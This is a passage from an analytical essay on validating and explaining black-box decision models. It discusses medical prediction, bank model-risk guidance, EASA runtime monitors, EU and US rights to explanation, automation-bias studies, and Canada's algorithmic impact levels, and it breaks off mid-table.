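The best-known objection to relying on performance comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate model, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The project's researchers noticed the pattern because it appeared in a readable set of rules learned from the same records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate.

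With invented numbers, the records might have looked like this:

| Asthma patients with pneumonia | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 960 | 48 | 5% |
| Received ordinary care | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

A model that puts the risk of death at 5.6% for asthma patients, compared with 11% for other patients, is correct. It will pass a test on new patients, a test at another hospital with the same habits, and a check of its calibration for asthma patients. But the estimate is misleading when a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home, because the low figure holds only for people who get intensive care.

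Defenders of validation blame the data and the way the model was used, and reply that better outcome data would have exposed the problem. If the records had shown who received which treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma patients do badly without intensive care. Splitting the patients in the table by treatment is enough to show this. With only forty patients, the true death rate could be anywhere from 9% to 36%, but even 9% is well above 5.6%. The defenders add that the original model was good for a different purpose, predicting who would die under current practice.

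They are right about this, but the reply has two weaknesses. Somebody must think of splitting the data by treatment, and the split would have been impossible if doctors had sent every asthma patient to intensive care. A trial that sent some of them home would have given the answer, but at an unacceptable risk to those patients. A doctor who reads the rule "asthma lowers the risk" can see that something is wrong without a trial.

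Caruana and colleagues preferred readable models in which they could correct the effect of asthma by hand. This approach also has a limit. Every patient's outcome reflects the treatment they received, so other patterns in the model can be just as misleading. A reader will catch the ones that look absurd but miss those that look plausible, and may even trust them more for having read them.

A hospital has to validate the decision it will use the model to make, which may differ from the prediction the model was trained to make. The rules and the network were built differently but had learned the same misleading pattern, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

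### What US bank regulators accept

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance that had shaped how American banks check their models. To validate a model under the new guidance, a bank assesses whether the model's design is sound, compares its outputs with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change.

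The first of these is hard to apply to black boxes, because there may be no theory behind the design to assess. According to the guidance, other assessments may be more practical for some models, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. A bank can therefore make up for a missing theory with SHAP scores or a comparison with another model. But SHAP scores can mislead even an honest examiner, and a model trained on the same records can share the same mistake, as the pneumonia models did. The comparison with real outcomes is better evidence than either.

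The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The guidance covers vendor models too, even when the vendor does not share its code and data. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use.

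All of this is weaker protection for the loan applicant than it may seem:

- The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that wrongly turns her down loses a little interest, so her refusal hardly registers.
- It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices.
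- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it asks for more rigour where a model matters more to the bank.
- It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves the bank to decide on suitable controls.

So this guidance would not cover a language model that an American bank used to assess her file. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds, "in the near future".

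### Aviation: a barrier around the black box

Aviation regulators can't rely on a clean test record for the most dangerous failures. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, addresses this in Issue 02 of its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper calls for *learning assurance*, a documented process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learned, and for explanations suited to pilots, engineers and accident investigators. If nobody can open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all these objectives, the applicant has to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, which EASA calls *safety risk mitigation*.

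One such layer is a monitor that checks the model's output during flight, shuts the function down if the output looks wrong, and switches to a conventional backup. Another is a switch that lets the pilot turn the function off when its errors become distracting. EASA also mentions "licensing" an AI system, somewhat as authorities license people.

When an independent monitor checks a model's outputs, testing the two separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a camera system that guides landings gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 landings, and the monitor misses one dangerous output in 1,000. Together they let a dangerous output through once in 10 million landings. Showing this by testing the combined system would take about 30 million landings in which no dangerous output gets through. Testing the parts separately would take about 30,000 landings with no dangerous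 output from the camera system and 3,000 trials in which the monitor catches a dangerous output, though this gives somewhat less confidence in the combined rate.

The multiplication is valid only if the model and the monitor fail independently. If fog blinds both the camera and the monitor, the monitor misses the bad outputs it was meant to catch. EASA therefore says the safety requirements may include independence between the safeguard and the model.

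EASA lets applicants use a safeguard to make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethical assessment. It also said that it would not at first accept machine learning in components with the two highest assurance levels, where a failure could do the most harm.

The next version of the paper, Proposed Issue 03, is not yet final. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The new version adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote from the operation or absent. EASA is developing binding rules separately. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposed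 AI regulations in November 2025, closed comments in March, and had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

A bank could use the same idea at little cost by running a scorecard next to its black box and sending an application to a loan officer whenever the two disagree sharply. This would catch some cases in which the complex model has reacted to an odd combination of facts, but not mistakes that both models share.

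### Saying what the system can and cannot do

The 2019 guidelines also list open communication about a system's capabilities among the measures that can stand in for an explanation. Test results are what give such a statement any content. "Our model is 99% accurate" has almost none, since a model that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate about a disease that one person in a hundred has. A useful statement for the loan might read:

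> This model estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan of up to €20,000 will fail to repay within two years. We tested version 4.2 on 12,000 loans from 2024. Of the borrowers it rated at a 2% to 4% risk, 3.1% failed to repay. For people with less than a year of credit history, its estimates were about a third too high. We have not tested it on self-employed applicants, and a loan officer decides those cases.

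The applicant still doesn't learn why she got 9%, but if she opened her first account eight months ago, she learns that estimates for people like her tend to be too high, and she can ask the bank what it did about that. The statement also works like a medicine's list of approved uses. EASA suggests that authorities ask early on what a system should *not* be used for. A bank that has to answer in writing will find it harder to quietly extend the model to mortgages.

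A statement of this kind describes the model in general. The model can also report how uncertain it is about a particular case. The 9% already expresses one sort of uncertainty, about whether the applicant will repay. A different sort concerns the estimate itself. If the bank retrains its model a hundred times on random draws from its past borrowers, and the estimates for her range from 4% to 16%, then it has seen few people like her and its 6% limit falls inside the range. The refusal then rests on very little. For another applicant the range might be 8% to 10%. (A narrow range shows only that the retrained models agree, and they could all have learned the March glitch.)

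A system can also *abstain*, which means passing a case to a person when it is too uncertain. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If it passes the 200 it is least certain about to a radiologist, and these include 35 of the 50 errors, it makes 15 errors on the remaining 800, a rate of 1.9% instead of 5%. The hospital then has to budget for the radiologist's time and measure her errors on the 200 difficult scans too.

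Abstention fails when a model is confidently wrong, which is a particular danger with inputs unlike its training data. A hospital should therefore test the abstention rule on unfamiliar scans as well as ordinary ones. A vendor can also improve its accuracy figure simply by having the model abstain more often, so the figure means little without the share of cases left out. That share should be broken down by group. If the network abstains on 15% of scans from one group of patients and 40% from another, the second group may wait longer for results.

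### Outputs that anyone can check

Some outputs can be checked directly, so they need neither a reason nor a track record. If a black box factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, regardless of how the model found the factors or how often it is wrong about other numbers.

In a computer-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a conventional program confirms that each one follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced such proofs for three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 AI systems were also producing them for research results. A model could fail 99 times in 100 and still be valuable, because the checker would reject the failures.

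People still have to trust the checking program, which can be far smaller and simpler than the model. They also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because it is easy to produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem by accident. The checker's approval doesn't help mathematicians understand why a theorem is true, but they can rely on the result without knowing why.

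Few of the outputs that trouble regulators are like this:

| Output | Possible check | When |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program confirms every step | Before anyone relies on it |
| Monthly income read from a payslip | The applicant looks at the payslip | Before the decision |
| A suspected tumour on a scan | A biopsy | Later, at some risk to the patient |
| A 9% risk of default | None for a single borrower | Never |

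The estimate in the last row differs from the other entries because only the record of many similar estimates can support or undermine it. If the bank lent to the applicant and she repaid, that would not refute the estimate, which implies that 91 out of 100 such borrowers will repay.

A test suite can show that a program written by AI works on the tested inputs, but the program may still fail on others. Unless somebody proves the program correct, the evidence that it works is a track record.

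EASA makes a similar distinction. An AI tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but a tool that people rely on in safety-related work without such verification should have to qualify to a level that matches the risk. The verification has to be full, but a radiologist who must reread every scan to check the network's reading saves no time, so she will be tempted to glance at it and agree. Once she does, the hospital is relying on the network's track record, which it may not have collected.

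## What the person affected needs in order to contest a decision

A strong track record shows that the bank's model is usually reliable, but to get her refusal reversed, an applicant has to show that something went wrong in her own case. The expert group wrote in 2019 that nobody can properly contest a decision without information about how it was made. A few lines later, it accepted records, audits and open communication as substitutes where an explanation is impossible. If both statements are right, either some people can't properly contest decisions about them, or some of these substitutes provide the information they need to do so.

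### Four things a challenge requires

To challenge the refusal of her €10,000 loan, the applicant needs the following:

1. She has to know that a model was involved. Otherwise she will assume that a loan officer weighed up her case, and won't ask what data went in.
2. She has to see those data, so that she can find the late payment that belonged to somebody else.
3. She has to learn what would have changed the result. With three hundred facts on file, this tells her which ones are worth disputing.
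4. She has to reach somebody who can reverse the decision.

None of the usual substitutes provides all four:

| Substitute | Knows a model was used | Sees her data | Learns what would have changed the result | Reaches someone who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored record | No | Yes, if the bank shows it to her | Only if somebody reruns the model | No |
| Audit | No | No | No | No |
| Published test results | Yes, if she finds them | No | No | No |
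| Counterfactual | Yes, if the bank gives its source | Only the facts it mentions | Yes | No |
| Human review | Not necessarily | Only if the reviewer shares them | Only if the reviewer reruns the model | Yes, if the reviewer has the authority |

Audits help the applicant least. If an auditor finds the glitch that penalises people who opened an account in March, the bank can reopen every refusal the glitch affected. But the applicant can't start that process herself and may never hear of it.

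How much explanation she needs depends on her complaint. If a fact is wrong, such as the stranger's late payment, she doesn't need to know the reason for the decision, because the bank can correct its records and rerun the model. The expert group's first statement was too strong for complaints of this kind.

Suppose instead that both late payments were hers, but she was in hospital when they were due. The model has no input for that. A loan officer might take it into account, but the applicant will think of mentioning it only if she knows that late payments counted against her. She therefore needs a counterfactual that includes the late payments, and a reviewer who is free to depart from the model.

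A complaint about the model itself is the hardest to make. The data on the applicant's file are correct, and nothing there shows that the model gives a higher estimate to accounts opened in March. She could discover this, or the use of a proxy for nationality, only by comparing her case with those of many other applicants. For faults like these, she depends on an auditor or a supervisor.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

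The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with most of this list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

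What it had told her was odd. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done its duty. CK sued again. The second court asked an expert what she would need, and the expert's list was long:

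- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The CJEU, which the second court had asked for guidance, ruled on 27 February 2025 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers had argued for years about whether that amounted to such a right. The main purpose of the right is to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, which she can't do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and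 principles it *actually applied*. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

The Court also ruled that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough to comply, because neither is concise and intelligible. The engineer's printout of the full computation has the same problem.

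Most importantly for black boxes, the complexity of the calculation does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. A bank that automates its refusals can't answer the applicant by saying that nobody can explain the 9%. The law is stricter here than both the 2019 guidelines and a proposal from a 2020 study for the European Parliament, which Pavlidis quotes. Under that proposal, companies would make their best efforts to give individual explanations, but balance this against the need for the most effective technology.

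The judgment does not ban black boxes, however. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can find and check such a counterfactual without understanding its own model, so most lenders can meet the Court's demand, at least in theory.

But a single counterfactual may not be enough. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, but doesn't mention the March glitch, she has arguably not learned the principles the bank actually applied. A court that took those words seriously could require the bank to disclose more.

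The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. The applicant may still receive only part of the explanation, but someone other than the bank will have reviewed the information.

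Enforcing such a right can also take so long that few people would persist over a phone contract. In this case, more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's answer, and the matter then went back to Vienna.

### Decisions that a person signs

The GDPR right applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. However, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender that buys a score and nearly always follows it therefore can't avoid the right just by having an officer sign. If the officer studies the file for half an hour and often decides against the model,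 the right may well not apply to the refusal.

*Article 86* of the AI Act fills part of that gap, because it also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of a system's output. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer if three conditions are met:

- The output came from one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list too, but Article 86 leaves them out.
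- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The bank must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in its procedure, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". National or EU law may make exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

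The bank might reply that its model estimated a 9% risk, that its limit is 6%, and that the loan officer followed the model. That reply would be true and would describe the system's role, but it wouldn't help the applicant contest the refusal. The CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR suggests that a court would require more, since the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help her do that. But Article 86 is worded more vaguely, and the phrase "main elements" may turn out to require very little.

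On a plain reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August, so she can already use it. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems, but the amended *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also warns companies against assuming a blanket postponement.

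A bank's lawyer could still object that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. Article 6, which classifies credit models as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections and won't apply to them until 2 December 2027, so on this reading no high-risk credit model exists in law until then. The applicant could answer that the annex already lists her case, and that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 could have added it to the postponed provisions. She could also point to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in which the European Parliament and the Council justify the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her. Her argument seems the better one, but a court may have to settle the question.

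The delay also applies to the AI Act's duty to inform people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. For another year, she may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role even though the Act does not require anyone to tell her that a system is involved.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more specific protection. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review by a person. For a €10,000 personal loan, these rights may matter more than Article 86.

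### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quoted the regulation in 2023, and the rule has no exception for models that nobody can explain.

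In May 2022, the bureau declared in a circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. This was stricter than the position of the European expert group, which had accepted other measures where an explanation is impossible. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how lenders use the bureau's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. Some lenders ticked whichever box came closest. Under the circular, ticking a box satisfies the law only if the reason on the form is specific and really was a principal one.

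The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, so neither is in force. The duty to give reasons remains, because the passages of Regulation B that the circulars interpreted are still there. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, and none of them is to the duty to give reasons.

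One of those changes does make the reasons less useful. The bureau removed the "effects test", under which a borrower could challenge a neutral-looking practice because it harmed a protected group more than others. Suppose the lender writes that the applicant hadn't lived at her address long enough. She may suspect that this requirement works against recent immigrants, but Regulation B no longer lets her argue that the effect alone makes the practice unlawful.

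Regulation B also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons to give. Its official commentary accepts more than one method. The lender may look for the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. With the toy scorecard from the loan example and invented averages, the two methods work like this:

| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
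|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 112 | 104 | 140 |
| Years at address | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Late payments | −60 | −42 | −15 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 18 points short on late payments and 5 short on years at her address, and her income is better than theirs. Compared with everyone, she is 45 short on late payments and 28 short on income. A letter that gives two reasons would list late payments first either way, but the second reason would be her years at her address under the first comparison and her income under the second. Both letters would be accurate and compliant. Using SHAP also requires choosing whom to compare her with.

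Unlike a scorecard, a black-box model doesn't assign points to each fact, so its owner needs a method such as SHAP to do it. The resulting points can be a poor guide to what would have changed the result. Lenders commonly put the top two SHAP factors in a letter to the applicant, but those factors may not accurately describe what the model did.

How easily an applicant can see and correct her data depends on where the lender got them. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The applicant can then ask that company for her file and dispute mistakes in it. Her rights are different if the lender got the data another way, as it might with her rental history.

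### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score whose formula is secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

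Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because the company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted his answers. The court disagreed. COMPAS relied on public records and Loomis's own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check both for errors. In terms of the list above, he knew about the score, could see the data and could appeal to a higher court, but he could not learn what would have changed the result.

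The court relied on two substitutes for the missing item. The first was a written warning that must accompany the scores whenever a judge sees them. It says that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that such tools need continual monitoring. The second was a rule that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence.

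These safeguards are weaker than they sound. The warning gives a judge reason to doubt the scores in general but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong, and a judge who has just read "high risk" can't easily forget it. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can check that. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the court's result but wrote separately that its lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

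The CJEU later resolved the same conflict by requiring the company to give its trade secret to a judge or supervisory authority, who decides what the person may learn. In Wisconsin, the company kept its formula secret. Loomis had far more at stake than CK, whose case concerned a €10 phone contract, but he received less information than she was entitled to.

### Is this more than anyone asks of people?

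So far the argument for reasons has been that they help people correct mistakes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave a broader one in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In outline:

1. Institutions such as banks, employers and courts have great power over people, and exercise it through rules that those people mostly did not choose.
2. People therefore have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who decide about them.
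3. They can't do this without knowing the rules and how the institution applied them.
4. That interest is important enough to give them a right to an explanation, unless providing it would cost too much.

To advocate for herself, the applicant needs an explanation both to find out whether the bank made a mistake and to plan, for example by paying off a debt before she applies again. Even somebody whom the model scored correctly therefore has a claim to an explanation. The need for self-advocacy is also a reason not to treat audits as a complete substitute for explanations. Even if auditors found every mistake and the bank corrected them all, she would be relying on other people to protect her interests and still couldn't speak up for herself.

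In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that people who demand to see a model's inner workings are holding it to a higher standard than they hold other people. People can't observe the processes in their own brains that lead to a decision, and the reasons they give are often wrong. Juries usually give no reasons at all. When a person does justify a decision, she refers to what she believed and wanted, not to her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a justification for a model's decision should be of the same everyday kind.

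They are right about the kind of explanation an applicant needs. The CJEU reached much the same view when it ruled that a formula is not enough, and Vredenburgh's argument does not require the applicant to inspect parameters. All of them have in mind a reason like "Two late payments counted heavily against you."

The disagreement begins when the bank has no such reason that it knows to be true. A loan officer can always come up with a reason, and may sincerely believe a mistaken one, but in lending the same standard applies to her decisions as to a model's. Regulation B applies to every creditor, and the 2022 circular described the duty as the same for machine learning and conventional methods. An officer who refuses a loan because of an accent and writes "late payments" has also broken the rule, although she is hard to catch. The bank therefore can't use officers' mistakes to argue that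 a merely plausible account of a model's decision should be acceptable.

Scale also justifies requiring somewhat more of a model than of a human decision-maker. An officer who handles 500 applications a year can treat at most 500 people badly in that time. If a bank runs 100,000 applications through one model, a single fault can affect many of them in the same way, and an applicant who reapplies on another day will face the same fault. The objection that humans often don't give reasons either is stronger against banning a model for not giving reasons when the jury or committee it replaces never gave them.

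### Whether human reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Human review is the substitute legislators choose most often, because only a person can supply the last item on the applicant's list. Its value depends on how often the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect.

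In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether described patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw a model's prediction. Some models were reasonably accurate, while others were deliberately biased, such as by always predicting pneumonia for people aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians were also shown which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model, as an explanation of its prediction. Without any help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

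| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary ones did good. The explanations could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have exposed the bias. But they recovered only about two percentage points of the loss, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in this way, so training might help.

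Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

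In a later trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI critically. All of them could consult advice from a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound advice. The trial is small and didn't include untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

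Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation made checking much less work than solving the maze themselves. Highlighting an X-ray doesn't save the doctor that work, because the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. The loan applicant can check "this late payment is on your file" in a minute, but nobody can check "your risk is 9%" for one person.

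These experiments tested people who see a model's output in the course of routine work. Someone reviewing a complaint has an advantage those people lacked, because the applicant can supply information the model never had, such as a hospital letter or proof that a debt belongs to someone else. But she can do this only if she knows what to dispute, so human review works best for people who already have the other three items on the list.

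A law Colorado passed in 2026 gives companies 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a plain description of the role their automated system played, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can also have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". According to Holland & Knight's (2026) summary, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have access to information about the system's inputs, its limitations and the principal factors behind the output.

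These are good criteria for a reviewer, and they exclude an officer who confirms a refusal after four seconds. But human review can't fully replace an explanation, because the reviewer needs the principal factors behind the decision, and nobody has a reliable list of them for a black box. She can partly make up for this if the bank lets her change facts and rerun the model, which takes no special skill.

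The right has a large exception: companies owe a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. In early December 2026, PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Law had adopted rules that spell out when a company may decline. A company will find it easiest to claim that review costs too much when the sums are small and the complaints are many, as with CK's phone contract.

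A bank that offers human review could test whether it works. It could have the reviewer read the file and write down her own decision before she sees the 9%, so that she doesn't anchor on it. It could also mix 100 refusals with known mistakes into the real complaints, as Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models. If the reviewers reverse 35 of them, an applicant with a good case has roughly a one-in-three chance of winning on review. The bank should also plant some sound refusals, because a reviewer who reverses every refusal would reverse all the mistaken ones too.

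## How the severity of consequences sets the explanation required

The 2019 guidelines make the explicability a system needs depend on how severe the consequences are if an output is wrong. Wrongly refusing a car loan does the applicant little harm if a reviewer reverses the decision within a week, but if the refusal stands, she may go without the car and lose the job she needed it for. But the guidelines give no way to measure severity, and the word covers four different things.

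### Size, number, reversibility and who bears the harm

| Wrong output | Harm to one person | Reach of a single fault | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film recommendation | A dull evening | Millions of viewers | No need | The viewer |
| Refusal of a €10,000 loan | Perhaps a lost job | Thousands of applicants | Mostly, if somebody acts soon | The applicant |
| A missed tumour | Perhaps death | Every patient the same version scans | Seldom | The patient |
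| Refusal of parole | Months or years in prison | Every prisoner with a score | Only the time still to serve | The prisoner |
| Release of a dangerous prisoner | Perhaps death | Every prisoner with a score | No | A stranger |

The main reason to give someone an individual explanation is the severity of the harm to her, while the number of people affected is more a reason for audits. If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and a twelfth of the applicants opened their accounts in March, the March glitch affects about 8,300 people, none of whom could detect it from her own file. A company that overcharges a million customers by €2 each should find the fault and repay them, because detailed explanations would help hardly any of them.

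Where nobody can undo the harm, the checks have to come before anyone acts on the model's output. A loan applicant can use an explanation after a bank refuses her, because the bank can still lend to her. A patient who loses a healthy breast because of a false alarm can use an explanation only to claim compensation.

Who bears the harm affects who will look for errors. A prisoner wrongly denied parole can appeal, but someone attacked by a wrongly released prisoner had no decision to appeal. Similarly, people rarely complain about getting a loan they can't repay. Explanations and appeals therefore mostly correct wrongful refusals, and testing has to find the wrongful approvals. A bank that loses only a little interest on each wrongful refusal also has little reason to look for them, so an outsider may have to.

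### Severity is not the chance of an error

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The 2019 passage concerns only severity, meaning how bad the consequences would be *if* the output were wrong. A vendor who replies that the model is wrong only once in 10,000 cases has not addressed how severe that one error would be.

Suppose one system makes 1,000 mistakes a year that cost €100 each, and another makes a single mistake that costs one person €100,000. The total loss is the same, but the person who lost €100,000 has a much stronger claim to know why than anyone who lost €100. Testing reduces the chance of an error, but a low error rate is no comfort to someone who has already suffered one. An explanation helps people who may be in that position.

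The probability of error still affects how useful explanations are. If reviewers have to read 10,000 sets of reasons to find one mistake, their time might be better used for testing. But claims of a very low error rate are hardest to check where the harm is worst, as the aviation example showed. A supervisor shouldn't let a vendor use a low probability to offset a possible disaster when there are too few trials to support that probability.

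### How Canada turns severity into four levels

Canada's federal government has turned this idea into a scoring system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it binds about 97 institutions and applies even when an officer makes the final decision and only sees the system's score while deciding. The directive does not cover programs that only enforce a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It does not cover private banks either, but a department could conceivably use the bank's model to award start-up grants.

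The department would have to fill in a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before using the system, and publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
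| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks, for example by consulting people, keeping audit trails and offering a way to appeal. The level then follows in three steps:

1. Add up the risk points.
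2. If the department has at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, which means 62 of the 77, take 15% off the risk score.
3. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum and read off the level.

The directive sets the duties for each level. The government amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table below lists the duties as they stood in the consultation draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024).

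| Level and score | Likely effects | Explanation | Final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | A published account of how the system works in general | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
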